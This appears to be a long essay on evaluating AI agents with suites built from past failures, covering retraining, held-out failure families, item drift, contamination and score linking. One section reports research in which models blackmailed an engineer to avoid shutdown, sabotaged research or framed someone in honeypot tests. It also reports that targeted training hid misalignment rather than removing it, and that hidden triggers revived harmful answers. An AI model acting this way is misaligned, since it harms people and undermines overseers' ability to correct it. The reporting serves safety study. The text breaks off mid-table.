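The theory optimistically assumes unlimited data, annotators who miss nothing and, except in the result about wrong labels, a model in the chosen class that could get everything right. But in one way it is more pessimistic than good practice warrants, because it controls only the average error on the mixture. A developer who reruns old failures as a regression suite and requires a high pass rate on each failure family would notice the kind of forgetting that the theorem allows.

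A more important difference is that most developers release their latest model instead of a vote among three. The ε² result gives no guarantee for a single model. By the same arithmetic, the second model can fail on up to 2ε of ordinary cases and the third on up to 3ε, because ordinary data make up a smaller share of each successive training set. Those failures would closely resemble the losses on ordinary data that Kaushik and colleagues measured.

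Shirali and colleagues also found a more elaborate design that reaches order ε³. It runs the three-model process three times and takes a vote over the three results, which requires up to nine rounds of annotation.

### Training close to a safety test

The most direct recent evidence on retraining how a model behaves, rather than what it knows, comes from Anthropic. In 2025, the company published a test in which Claude and other models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional company to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe several attempts to train this behaviour away. They measured the results on three kinds of honeypot: blackmail, sabotaging research, and framing someone for a crime. They used models pretrained before Anthropic published the original test, so the models could not have read about it.

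Researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios much like the test. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts from these scenarios in which the assistant was tempted to misbehave but never did. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%, which surprised them.

They then generated better answers to the same kind of scenario by adding instructions about openness and respect for rules, and removed those instructions before training. In the new transcripts, the assistant more often explained why the tempting action was wrong. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and a training set nearly three times as large reduced it to about 1%.

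Kutasov and colleagues report that training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on held-out automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations, even though it nearly eliminated the problem on the original test. They consider this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it.

A very different dataset worked better. In its conversations, a user asks the assistant for advice about their own ethical dilemma, so the assistant has no chance to blackmail or sabotage anyone itself. This dataset improved the honeypot results just as much with 3 million tokens of text, compared with about 85 million for the largest set of near-copies. It also gave the best overall result on an older version of the audit. The quality of the answers again mattered most. Without the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution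 (Anthropic's written description of how Claude should behave), the misalignment rate was 19%.

Anthropic's released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the near-copies and had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the near-copies. These two models differ in many other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are stronger evidence. OpenAI, by contrast, claimed that improving on tests derived from incidents led to safer behaviour in use, but it gave no figures.

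Repairs can also leave a weakness that the usual test doesn't detect. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure computer code, which makes the model give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. They then tried to repair it with up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. Harmful answers to the standard questions almost disappeared. But when the researchers asked the same questions and told the model to format its answer as Python code, the rate was about ten times as high.

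The rate of harmful answers was still only 0.41%, so the retraining had fixed most of the problem. The standard test missed much more when good and bad data were mixed from the start. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test and 22.3% of the time with the coding instruction. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data was fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no harmful answers to "How do I make a quick buck?" but gave them 4.3% of the time when "in the maritime industry" was added to the question.

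These training sets are deliberately extreme, and a support agent that refunds the wrong order has a more ordinary fault. Even so, a team should test a repaired model in conditions like those where the fault first appeared, as well as in conditions like those of the repair data. If the shop's agent learned its habit from old transcripts in a particular format, the team should include that format in the test.

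### Rebuilding a test with fresh items

When a developer may have trained on a public benchmark, outsiders can write new items to the same specification and compare the scores. In 2024, for example, researchers at Scale AI built GSM1k to match GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some families of models scored clearly lower on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised the old ones or others very like them. The leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

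An agent may score lower on new variants of a failure because it memorised the old ones or because the new ones are harder. The shop can check this by keeping version 1 of its agent, from before any training on failures, and testing it on both sets. If version 1 passes old and new variants equally often while version 2 does much better on the old ones, version 2's gap probably comes from training on the old variants. If both versions do worse on the new variants by the same amount, the new variants are harder.

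Fresh variants of old test items still test the same weakness. Anthropic's results suggest that a model can improve a lot on one kind of scenario and hardly at all on others, so a team also needs items that test weaknesses it hasn't trained the model on.

### Withholding whole failure families

Suppose the shop has collected 40 failure families. Before any retraining, it randomly chooses ten families to hold out in full, then trains on the other 30. Afterwards, one person writes new variants of the 30 trained families without using the original generator, and the generator produces more. The shop then runs the old and new versions of the model on all of these items, including the held-out ones, and on a random sample of ordinary conversations.

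The table shows made-up pass rates for four possible outcomes.

| Items | Before training | Memorised the items | Learned the generator's habits | Repaired the known weaknesses | Learned something broader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained items | 20% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Fresh variants from the same generator | 20% | 25% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fresh variants from another writer | 20% | 20% | 30% | 90% | 90% |
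| Withheld families | 20% | 20% | 20% | 25% | 60% |

The trained items alone can't distinguish these outcomes. The variants from another writer show whether the agent has learned to handle the known faults in new circumstances. The withheld families show whether it has learned anything that helps with other faults. If it hasn't, the repair may still be worthwhile because customers will no longer run into those 30 problems, but the shop has no reason to expect fewer failures of kinds it hasn't seen.

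Choosing the withheld families at random also controls for regression to the mean. The team collected the trained and withheld families in the same way, so luck affects both alike. If the pass rate rises by five points on the withheld families and by 70 on fresh variants of the trained ones, luck can explain at most about five points of either rise.

The random sample of ordinary conversations is mainly useful for detecting harm. If the old agent fails in 10 of 2,000 conversations and the new one fails in 30, the difference is about three standard errors, and the retraining has probably broken something. An improvement from 10 failures to 6 could easily be chance, so the sample is unlikely to confirm a modest repair even when the repair is real.

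Ten withheld families also allow only a rough estimate. If the items in a family tend to pass or fail together, the share of families that the agent passes has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points, compared with up to 8 for 40 families. Writing more variants of the same ten families would barely help, so a small team may have to wait several rounds before it can say much about transfer to new faults.

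The withheld families also lose their value if the team uses them every time it picks a version, because this brings back the winner's curse. The team should make its everyday choices with other items and run the withheld families only on versions it is about to release. After a few releases, it can move them into the training set and withhold newly collected families instead.

The strongest objection to withholding a family is that the shop knowingly leaves a fault in the product. For a misdirected refund, a few weeks' delay is probably acceptable. If the agent had disclosed a customer's address, the shop should fix the fault at once. It can withhold only the less serious families, or block a serious fault with ordinary software while keeping its items out of training. Either choice limits what the results apply to. If every withheld family is minor, for example, the test can't show whether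 the training would prevent serious faults the shop hasn't yet discovered.

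## Whether item difficulty stays the same from round to round

Version 1 of the online shop's agent passed one of the six kettle items written from its failure, and version 2 passed one of the six items about cancelled orders. These matching scores don't show that the two sets are equally hard, because each score came from a different model. If the cancelled-order items are harder, version 2 did better than version 1 despite the equal scores. The team could find out by testing both sets on outside models whose failures weren't used to write either one.

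An item's difficulty can also change after it enters the suite. If models of the same ability passed a kettle item 30% of the time in January and 80% in June, its difficulty has drifted. A team that sees only the overall score can easily mistake this drift for the effect of adding harder or easier items.

### Stronger source models produce harder questions

*Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) provides the classic evidence that new rounds get harder. The researchers trained BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa (listed from weakest to strongest, all now obsolete) on SQuAD, a collection of ordinary questions about Wikipedia passages. Paid workers read a passage, wrote a question and highlighted the answer, and they kept the question only if the model's answer shared too few words with theirs. The researchers collected 12,000 questions against each model, then had other people answer the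 test questions.

| Source model | Attempts that beat the model | Average time per task | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 552 seconds | 78.5 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 722 seconds | 76.9 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 686 seconds | 73.7 |

The human score, which measures how closely people's answers overlap with the answer key out of 100, falls steadily as the source model gets stronger. Writing time doesn't rise as consistently. Workers took longest against BERT, slightly less time against RoBERTa, and the least time against BiDAF. These times are per task, and each task called for up to five questions that beat the model.

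The questions became harder for models too, and bias against the source model can't fully explain the increase. A newly trained BERT scored 27.3 on the questions that had fooled BERT and 23.0 on those that had fooled RoBERTa.

Some of the added difficulty may come from worse questions. At least one of three other people gave a matching answer for 88.0% of the questions written against BiDAF and 82.6% of those written against RoBERTa. Bartolo and colleagues removed the unmatched questions from their test sets, probably including some that were valid but very hard. A team that skips this check may mistake a growing share of ambiguous items for growing difficulty.

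### The same skill or odder cases

Harder items are useful for tracking progress if they require more of the same skill, but less useful if each round only adds more unusual exceptions.

Training results suggest that questions that fool a weaker model require many of the same skills as questions that fool a stronger one. After training on 10,000 ordinary questions, RoBERTa scored 22.1 on the questions that had fooled RoBERTa. After training on the same number of questions that had fooled the much weaker BiDAF, it scored 39.9. Training on questions written against RoBERTa itself raised the score only slightly more, to 41.0. If the hardest set had relied mostly on weaknesses specific to RoBERTa, training on BiDAF's failures should have helped much less.

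Bartolo and colleagues also labelled 100 questions from each set by what they required of a reader. In SQuAD, the passage stated 57% of the answers almost word for word, compared with 8% in the set written against BiDAF. Questions that needed outside knowledge or several steps of inference became more common as the source model got stronger. Readers need these abilities, so the later questions weren't just tricks.

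But the mixture also reflected each model's weaknesses. Comparisons, such as which of two people won office first, made up 11% of the questions written against BiDAF but 1% for BERT and 3% for RoBERTa. Training on questions written against stronger models also helped less with ordinary questions. RoBERTa scored 80.0 on SQuAD after training on the questions that fooled BiDAF, 75.1 with those that fooled BERT, and 72.1 with those that fooled RoBERTa. Later rounds therefore tested a harder and somewhat different mixture of skills, and a round's average difficulty alone would not show the change in the mixture.

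### Why an old item changes

The most familiar cause is leakage, where training on an item makes it easier for the model without improving the model's skill. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, analysed versions of Llama-2-7B that earlier researchers had deliberately trained on benchmark test sets. In the standard condition, these models' advantage on the original wording over a paraphrase was 18.7 percentage points larger than the clean base model's.

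A developer can also train on the weakness without using the test item. In *Beat the AI*, the training and test questions came from different passages. Training on questions that had fooled RoBERTa still raised its score on test questions of that kind from 22.1 to 41.0, while its score on ordinary questions fell from 82.8 to 72.1. The gap between the hard and ordinary questions shrank from 61 points to 31. The same training made the hard questions only slightly easier for BiDAF, whose score on them rose from 13.5 to 16.0.

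An item's difficulty can change while the customer's message stays the same, because the right answer can change. Suppose the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14. An item about a kettle bought 20 days ago used to require a refund and now requires a polite refusal. If nobody updates the answer key, an agent that follows the new policy fails. If someone does update it, the item becomes harder for agents that learned the old policy.

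Even when an item's official answer stays the same, its context can change. *Measuring educational standards* (Goldstein, 2004) describes a study that gave British pupils the same reading test from the late 1940s to the early 1960s. The researchers argued that changes in language and the curriculum had made the test harder, so lower scores didn't prove that pupils read less well.

Finally, a team may replace the grader or its written criteria. If a new grader rejects one in seven of the answers the old one accepted, a 70% pass rate on an item falls to 60%. OpenAI gave changed graders as one reason not to compare GPT-6 Astra's safety scores with those in older system cards.

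In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) found answer keys that had inherited mistakes from older automatic judges. In one item about business etiquette in Japan, the answer marked as better claims that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. A better judge would presumably reverse that key, and models that had failed the item would then pass.

A team can separate some of these causes with little work. When it changes graders, it can have the old and new graders score the same saved answers, so that any difference comes from the grader. It can also rerun a stored model from an earlier round. If that model's pass rate changes by more than its usual variation, the cause must be the grader, the answer key, or the tools and data the model uses, because leakage and retraining affect only models trained later.

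### Item parameter drift

In educational testing, item parameter drift is a change in an item's properties over time. In *Multilevel Modeling of Item Parameter Drift* (2012), Albano and Rodriguez follow a 1983 paper by Goldstein in defining it as a form of differential item functioning in which the groups are people tested at different times. An item has drifted if people of the same ability have a different chance of passing it in different years.

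In the classic study, *Item Pool Maintenance in the Presence of Item Parameter Drift* (1988), Bock, Muraki and Pfeiffenberger used results from five administrations of the College Board's physics test over ten years. They compared a model in which each item's difficulty stayed constant with models in which it followed a straight line over time, followed a curve, or took a separate value at each administration. They also tried letting each item's discrimination vary over time. The model in which difficulty followed a straight line fitted best.

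Bock and colleagues found that the direction of drift depended on an item's content and followed changes in what American schools emphasised in physics. An item could become easier without being leaked if teachers spent more time on its topic. They found no evidence that discrimination drifted.

NWEA (2021), which runs the MAP Growth school tests, considers it likely that some items will become easier over time and others harder. With enough test-takers, even trivial drift in difficulty becomes statistically significant. Albano and Rodriguez analysed eight questions about school safety from 60,000 student surveys. A model that let item difficulty drift fit the data significantly better, yet no item moved by as much as 0.1 logits (the unit of the Rasch scale) per survey. Researchers have treated shifts of 0.5 logits or more as a problem. A shift of 0.5 logits can raise a 50% chance of passing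 to 62%.

### Finding the item that moved

To detect drift, testers estimate item difficulties separately for each period, align the two scales using items they believe are stable, and flag any item whose difficulty has shifted by more than the measurement error.

Suppose 200 models take the same five items in each of two periods. The software sets the average difficulty to zero both times, as is common. The table gives the estimates in logits, where a lower number means an easier item.

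| Item | Period 1 | Period 2 | Raw change | Change after alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | −1.00 | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| B | −0.50 | −0.10 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| C | 0.00 | +0.30 | +0.30 | 0.00 |
| D | +0.50 | +0.75 | +0.25 | −0.05 |
| E | +1.00 | −0.20 | −1.20 | −1.50 |

The five raw changes have to add up to zero because the software fixed the average difficulty in both periods. When E became much easier, the other four items therefore appeared harder. If the team has good reason to believe that A to D are stable, it subtracts their average change, 0.30, from every item's change. After that, A to D barely change and E is 1.5 logits easier. A model of ability zero on the first scale passed E 27% of the time in the first period and 62% in the second.

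With 200 test-takers, the standard error of one difficulty estimate is about 0.17. The standard error of E's aligned change is about 0.27, because it combines the errors from both periods and from the alignment. E moved by more than five times that, so the team should flag it. With only 30 models per period, the standard error would be at least 0.58, and a drift of one logit could go unnoticed.

Stahl and Muckle (2007), in *Investigating Drift Displacement in Rasch Item Calibrations*, simulated how making 10%, 20% or 50% of test items easier affects the apparent difficulty of the rest. The unchanged items always appeared harder, but the shift was large enough to look significant only when half the items had drifted. They compared that condition to a serious security breach, and a developer deliberately creates a similar one by retraining a model on most of its stored failures.

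Alignment also depends on correctly identifying the stable items. Testers often begin with all the items, remove those whose difficulty appears to have changed, align again, and repeat until the list stops changing. This works if most items are stable. If A to D had all become easier by the same amount and E had not changed, the procedure would report that E had become harder.

In the Rasch model, the chance of passing depends only on ability minus difficulty, so if every item becomes one logit easier, the models' answers look the same as they would if every model had become one logit more able. More data can't separate these two cases. Goldstein makes the same point about exams, where nobody can tell better candidates from an easier test without further assumptions. A team therefore needs a reason from outside the scores to believe that the items it treats as stable haven't changed in difficulty,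 such as records showing that nobody trained a model on them or on anything similar.

### What researchers have measured on language models

In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) applied these steps to about 100 models, but compared languages instead of periods. They aligned each language with English using the quarter of the items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages, then tested the rest for shifts. They traced the instability to particular items rather than to whole languages being harder. On a set of 250 mathematics problems, an item's difficulty rank typically varied by about 48 places across 11 languages. Translating an item can change its difficulty considerably, so the shop shouldn't assume that a translated kettle item keeps its old difficulty value.

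In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) measured change between versions of the same model family. He gave 2,000 multiple-choice questions to four small models (Llama 3 and 3.1, and Qwen 2.5 and 3, with 7 to 8 billion parameters), asking each question ten times. Qwen's overall score rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. By his criterion, 306 questions became easier for the newer Qwen, 254 became harder, and the other 1,440 didn't change reliably. His counts for Llama are inconsistent, with 426 changed questions in some places and 591 in others, so the Qwen figures are safer to use.

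The criterion is lenient enough to count a rise from five to seven correct answers in ten as reliable, although that could easily be luck. But most of the changes were far larger. Among the 560 Qwen questions that changed, the median change was nine answers in ten.

Cacioli also reports that the number of declines was within what chance could produce, but this doesn't mean the declines were noise. His limit of 299 is almost exactly what you would get by randomly swapping the labels "old" and "new" on each of the 560 changed questions. The test therefore appears to check whether more questions changed in one direction than in the other, and it provides little evidence about whether individual questions changed.

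If a single ability scale explained the results, most questions would show a small improvement, rather than hundreds showing large changes in both directions. The changes also differed between model families. Questions that became easier for Llama were only slightly more likely to become easier for Qwen (a correlation of 0.11), and Llama got worse at physics while Qwen got worse at law. The difficulty of most of these questions depended on the particular model and version, rather than changing for models in general.

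### Searching for contaminated items

Other researchers look for leaked items in the pattern of answers. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated a guessing rate for each of 41,871 benchmark items and suggest that unusually high rates may be a sign of contamination. But they used only 12 models, and the highest rates were mainly on multiple-choice benchmarks, where a weak model can guess or exploit clues in the options. A high guessing rate is therefore a reason to inspect an item, but it doesn't prove that the item leaked.

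Evaluators can also search for suspicious models with a person-fit statistic, which measures how improbable a model's answers are given its estimated ability (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*). A model of ability −1 should pass an item of difficulty 2 about 5% of the time. If its answers are independent, it should pass three such items in a row about once in 10,000 tries. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025) reports that weak models with at least three correct answers to very hard medical questions in one topic mostly fell below the cutoff for a normal pattern. These models may have seen the questions before or had unusual training in that topic.

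In a more direct test, Xiao and Cheng compare a model's score on original questions with its score on paraphrases, which require the same skill in different words. They subtract the gap that a clean model shows, because paraphrasing can make a question harder. On HellaSwag, paraphrasing alone accounted for a gap of about 21 points.

The method flagged 75% of the models in the standard leaked condition and neither of the two control models trained only on legitimate data. It missed every model trained on the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng could catch those models by adding newly written questions, but a developer could defeat that check by training on the new questions too.

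They then applied both comparisons to 47 public models on four benchmarks. Both comparisons found an advantage on the original wording in only three of the 188 model-benchmark pairs. The largest was for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on school mathematics problems. This is good evidence that few of those models had a large private advantage, but the models are old, and the method can't detect leakage that helped all of them equally.

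Xiao and Cheng also tried to detect leakage by grouping models by whether they came out before or after a benchmark. For nine of 11 benchmarks in one dataset, there were no earlier models. In a larger dataset, the earlier models were few and weak, and on one benchmark the estimated effect was positive or negative depending on how it was averaged. Newer models have had more chances to see old items, but they are also better, so release dates can't separate leakage from ability.

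### When an item becomes easier for one developer only

Suppose the shop's agent has an ability of 0 and passes an item of difficulty 1 about 27% of the time. After retraining, its ability on items unrelated to the training is 0.2, which predicts a pass rate of 31%, but it passes the item 92% of the time. Other companies' models pass the item as often as before. The item has become about 3.2 logits easier for this agent than its general ability would predict.

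A score of 92% doesn't explain the agent's advantage on the item, because an agent that memorised the answer and one that learned to check order dates would both get that score. Running the item another thousand times would only measure the advantage more precisely.

Land and Bikel found this problem in real models. They identified items on which the strongest models tended to disagree with the answer key, usually because the key was wrong. Reward models, which score other models' answers during training, agreed with these wrong keys 38% of the time on average, and one of them, Skywork-Reward V2, agreed 78% of the time. Skill can't explain agreement with a wrong answer, so this result is more informative than a high score on correct items would be. Yet Land and Bikel say that one can't tell from the answers alone whether the cause was accidental contamination or training or selection that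 followed the benchmark too closely.

A similar problem arises in schools when an item becomes easier only where teachers have covered its topic. The pupils there may have learned the topic, or they may have practised that one question. Sukin (2010), in *Item Parameter Drift as an Indication of Differential Opportunity to Learn*, treats drift as a possible sign of such differences in teaching. An examiner who drops every drifting item to avoid rewarding coaching may also discard evidence of learning.

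The shop needs evidence beyond the item itself. Its training records can show whether the agent saw the item or a close copy, which no outsider can check from the scores. If the records show no such exposure, new variants by a different writer can show whether the agent learned more than the original wording.

Even after a real repair, a pass on the item is better evidence that a developer trained on this weakness than that the model is more capable in general. The item therefore belongs in the developer's own regression suite, not in a comparison with another company's model.

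## Whether scores from different rounds can be compared

A model's score can fall even as the model improves, if the suite gets harder faster than the model gets better. Under the Rasch model, for instance, an agent with an ability of 1.0 passes 80% of a first-round suite whose items all have a difficulty of −0.39. By the second round, the agent's ability has risen to 1.4, but the items now all have a difficulty of 0.78, so it passes 65%.

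| | First-round items | Second-round items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old agent (ability 1.0) | 80% | 55% |
| New agent (ability 1.4) | 86% | 65% |

The new agent scores higher on both sets of items, by six points on one and ten on the other. But a team that tests each version only on the suite in use at the time sees the score fall from 80% to 65% and wrongly concludes that the agent got worse.

Rerunning the old agent on the new items would give the team the missing 55%. Testing every later version on a fixed set of old items would give it the 86%. If the team repeats only a few anchor items in both rounds, it can estimate how much the two suites differ in difficulty and use that to calculate the missing scores. Or it can report each round separately and make no claim about the change.

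### Rerunning the old models

The online shop can easily rerun version 2 of its agent on the full suite of 52 items. Version 2 passed only one of the six items added in the second round, so it scores 44 out of 52, or 85%. Version 3 scored 94% on the same suite, an improvement of nearly ten points, whereas the managers saw an improvement of one point.

That comparison favors version 3, because the six new items came from version 2's failure and version 3 may have trained on some of them. A rerun tests both versions on the same items but doesn't remove this bias.

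Old models also get harder to run. The evaluation group METR rates each model by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, it re-estimated the time horizons of only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the rest were no longer publicly available, and the oldest would have needed major changes to the software that lets them use tools. METR left out others because they had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend.

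| Model | Time horizon on the old suite | On the new suite | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as that of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 59 times as long on the new one, although neither model had changed. Without the reruns, a reader would have compared GPT-4's 8.5 minutes on the old suite with GPT-5's 214 minutes on the new one and found a ratio of 25, which differs from the result on either suite.

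The estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 also fell, from 165 days by the old estimates to 131 days by the new ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no strict rule for choosing them. Most new estimates fall within the old confidence intervals, but those intervals show the range of estimates that an entirely new set of tasks might give, and 155 of the 170 old tasks stayed in the suite, some of them revised.

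METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it, so its scale doesn't depend on which models were tested. This avoids some of the problems below, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and the other 26 times are estimates.

### A frozen core

The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of young Americans since 1969, has kept a frozen core for decades. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) traces this to the early 1980s, when a new contractor redesigned the tests and nobody knew whether the new results would be comparable with the old. NAEP therefore gave the new design to large samples and kept giving the old one to smaller samples. The old design became the Long-Term Trend test, which allows comparisons back to the early 1970s, while the main test has changed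 with school curricula.

Keeping a frozen test alongside a changing one means paying for two tests, and the frozen items become dated. The mathematics objectives of 1970 included slide-rule computation, and NAEP suspended the science trend test in 2004 mainly because its content was badly out of date. Kolen, in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP*, gives the example of a question about acid rain that appeared four times between 1978 and 1988. The question became easier over that period, presumably because the news had covered acid rain and not because pupils knew more science.

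A core also measures only the skills it was built to test. Haertel notes that NAEP's two trend lines don't quite match where they overlap. The shop's original 40 items would make a natural core, but they hardly show the agent's progress on refunds, and there are only three more of them left for the agent to pass.

Kolen favours further study of two designs, one of which keeps a separate trend test but replaces a few of its items at a time. When NAEP has to change more than that, it runs a bridge study, in which equivalent samples take the old and the new version in the same year. Any difference in scores beyond chance then comes from the change in procedure. According to Haertel, scores on the two versions of the trend test differed by only a few points in 2004.

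### The false fall of 1986

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) became more careful about comparing scores from different rounds after its 1986 reading test. Scores for 17-year-olds had fallen implausibly far since 1984. Nine-year-olds also did worse, though by less, and 13-year-olds did slightly better. The test reused questions from 1984, but their positions in the booklets, the questions around them and the time pressure on pupils had changed.

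In *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988) ruled out mistakes in sampling, scaling and quality control as explanations for the decline in reading scores. The existing data didn't let them determine how much changes in procedure had contributed. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that a panel of experts still blamed those changes, though one member, Jeanne Chall of Harvard, objected because she thought the decline was real.

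To find out, NAEP gave both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to samples of pupils in 1988, according to Education Week. The study found only a slight decline between 1984 and 1986, followed by a return to the 1984 level. NAEP still withheld the 1986 results because it didn't fully understand them. Rothman (1990), in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed*, quotes the study's advice: "When measuring change, do not change the measure." The study also recommended counting a new item towards long-range trends only after it has appeared in two consecutive assessments.

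NAEP now groups its questions into blocks, and the questions in a block always appear together. Its technical documentation, *Context Effects* (2008), treats a question's estimated difficulty as valid only in the setting where pupils saw it.

An AI model usually takes each item in a fresh session, so the order of items matters less than it does for students, who get tired. But a model's results can still depend on its standing instructions, its tools and its limits on time or text. METR replaced the software that runs its tests at the same time as it enlarged the suite, and a similar double change had misled NAEP. METR therefore ran five models on the old tasks under both the old and new software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old software. Three models also took the new suite under both, with almost identical results, so METR could attribute most of the change in its estimates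 to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

### Linking two rounds through repeated items

Suppose the team calibrates two rounds separately, using a different group of models for each. The software sets zero at the group's average ability, so zero represents a different ability level on each scale. Four anchor items appear in both rounds.

| | First-round scale | Second-round scale | Second round after linking |
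| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anchor A | −0.90 | −1.50 | −0.90 |
| Anchor B | −0.30 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Anchor C | +0.20 | −0.30 | +0.30 |
| Anchor D | +1.00 | +0.40 | +1.00 |
| Average of the anchors | 0.00 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| New items | not used | +0.18 | +0.78 |
| New agent's ability | not tested | +0.80 | +1.40 |

The anchors look 0.6 easier in the second round because the second group of models is 0.6 more able. The team adds 0.6 to every second-round figure, which puts the new items' difficulty at 0.78 and the new agent's ability at 1.40. The old agent's ability was 1.0, so the new agent is 0.4 more able, even though the score on the current suite fell from 80% to 65%.

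With only four anchors, the estimate of the shift is rough. If 30 models answer each round, each item's difficulty has a standard error of at least 0.37, so the shift has a standard error of at least 0.26 (0.37 × √2 / √4). That is more than half the gain the team wants to measure. With 25 anchors, the shift's standard error could fall to about 0.10.

If items also differ in discrimination, the team may have to stretch the second scale as well as shift it. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) describes a method for item banks that keep changing. The method gives more weight to anchors with more answers and drops any anchor whose estimates haven't stabilized. It also repeats the link for many plausible sets of item values, so that every item's estimates reflect uncertainty about the link.

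The choice of anchors matters as much as the number. They should represent the whole test in content and difficulty, and keep the same wording and roughly the same position. *Report on the 2006 and 2007 Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test Grade 3* (Geisinger, Foley and colleagues, 2007) describes a common design, used in Florida's school tests. Four of about 30 versions of the booklet contained anchors, roughly 28 in all, which didn't count towards anyone's score. The state could therefore publish the scored questions and keep the anchors secret.

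### When the anchors become easier

Now suppose that developers train on the anchors between rounds, and each anchor becomes 0.5 easier for every model in the second group. On the second-round scale the anchors average −1.1 instead of −0.6. The team adds 1.1 to every value on that scale, which puts the new agent at 1.9. Its measured gain is 0.9, but its real gain was 0.4. An agent that hadn't improved at all would seem to have gained 0.5.

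The error doesn't show up in the answers, because the new items also move up by 0.5, from 0.78 to 1.28, and the predicted pass rate stays at 65%. The same is true of any drift that affects all the items equally.

If only one of the four anchors had leaked, the error would be 0.125, and the team might notice that this anchor differed from the other three. The errors also add up when each round links only to the one before. After four rounds in which the anchors became 0.5 easier each time, the scale would be off by 2.0. A model that should pass half the items of a given difficulty would then look like one that passes 88%.

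This happened in Florida in 2006, though without any cheating. The share of third-graders rated proficient in reading had been rising by one to three points a year, then jumped from 67% to 75% in 2006 and fell to 69% in 2007. Geisinger and colleagues found that the 2006 anchors appeared on average 19 places earlier in the booklet than when they were last used, and the 2007 anchors about five places earlier. Children do better on questions near the start, so the anchors had become easier, and linking the scores through them made the children appear to read better.

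Scores had jumped by eight points in other grades, so chance or real progress may have played a part. But Geisinger and colleagues considered the anchors by far the most likely explanation, and the 2007 figure roughly fits the earlier trend. They advised the state not to rescore the 2006 tests, because no formula existed for undoing the effect of the move.

Exposure has a similar effect. Stedman's *The NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessment* (2009) reports that pupils in the 1970s scored higher on NAEP items that the program had made public. The shop therefore can't use any item it has trained on as an anchor, but it could use items from the failure families it withholds, for as long as it withholds them.

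The shop can also link rounds through models instead of items. When equivalent samples of pupils are available, NAEP prefers to match their results rather than rely on repeated questions. The shop can do the same with its panel of stored outside models. Their abilities are already known, so their results on each new item place it on the old scale, and no old item has to stay secret. This stops working once the new items are so hard that the panel fails all of them. The shop therefore has to add stronger models while the older ones can still pass some of the items, so that the two groups overlap.

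### Growing Pains

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, April 2026) tests anchors on language models at scale. Its motivation is that new datasets keep arriving and few people can afford to run every model on all of them, so models end up with scores from different collections of tests. The usual statistical method is to re-estimate every item and every model each time a dataset arrives. That takes more computation as the suite grows, and it shifts the scale, so old ability estimates can no longer be compared with new ones.

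They used fixed parameter calibration instead, a standard technique in educational testing. Their formula allows for several abilities at once:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·θ + d)))

Here θ is a list of a model's abilities, a is a list of how strongly the item depends on each of them, and d represents how easy the item is. The procedure has four steps:

1. Reference models answer the first dataset, and the software estimates a and d for every item.
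2. The software groups similar items and picks the most representative item from each group as an anchor.
3. When a new dataset arrives, the software estimates its items while holding all earlier anchors at their old values, then picks new anchors from it.
4. A new model answers only the anchors. Its answers give its abilities, which predict its score on the full datasets.

Habba and colleagues tried this on two collections of existing results, one with 395 models on the six datasets of Hugging Face's first Open LLM Leaderboard and the other with 428 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU. They added the datasets one at a time in random order and checked after each addition how well the anchors predicted every test model's score on the newest dataset.

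With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by two to three percentage points on average, and the error stayed low as the chain of datasets grew. On the leaderboard, a new model would answer 600 questions instead of about 29,000. The table shows how closely the predicted rankings matched the full ones, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Collection | Questions per dataset | Random questions | Fixed anchors | Everything re-estimated |
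| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
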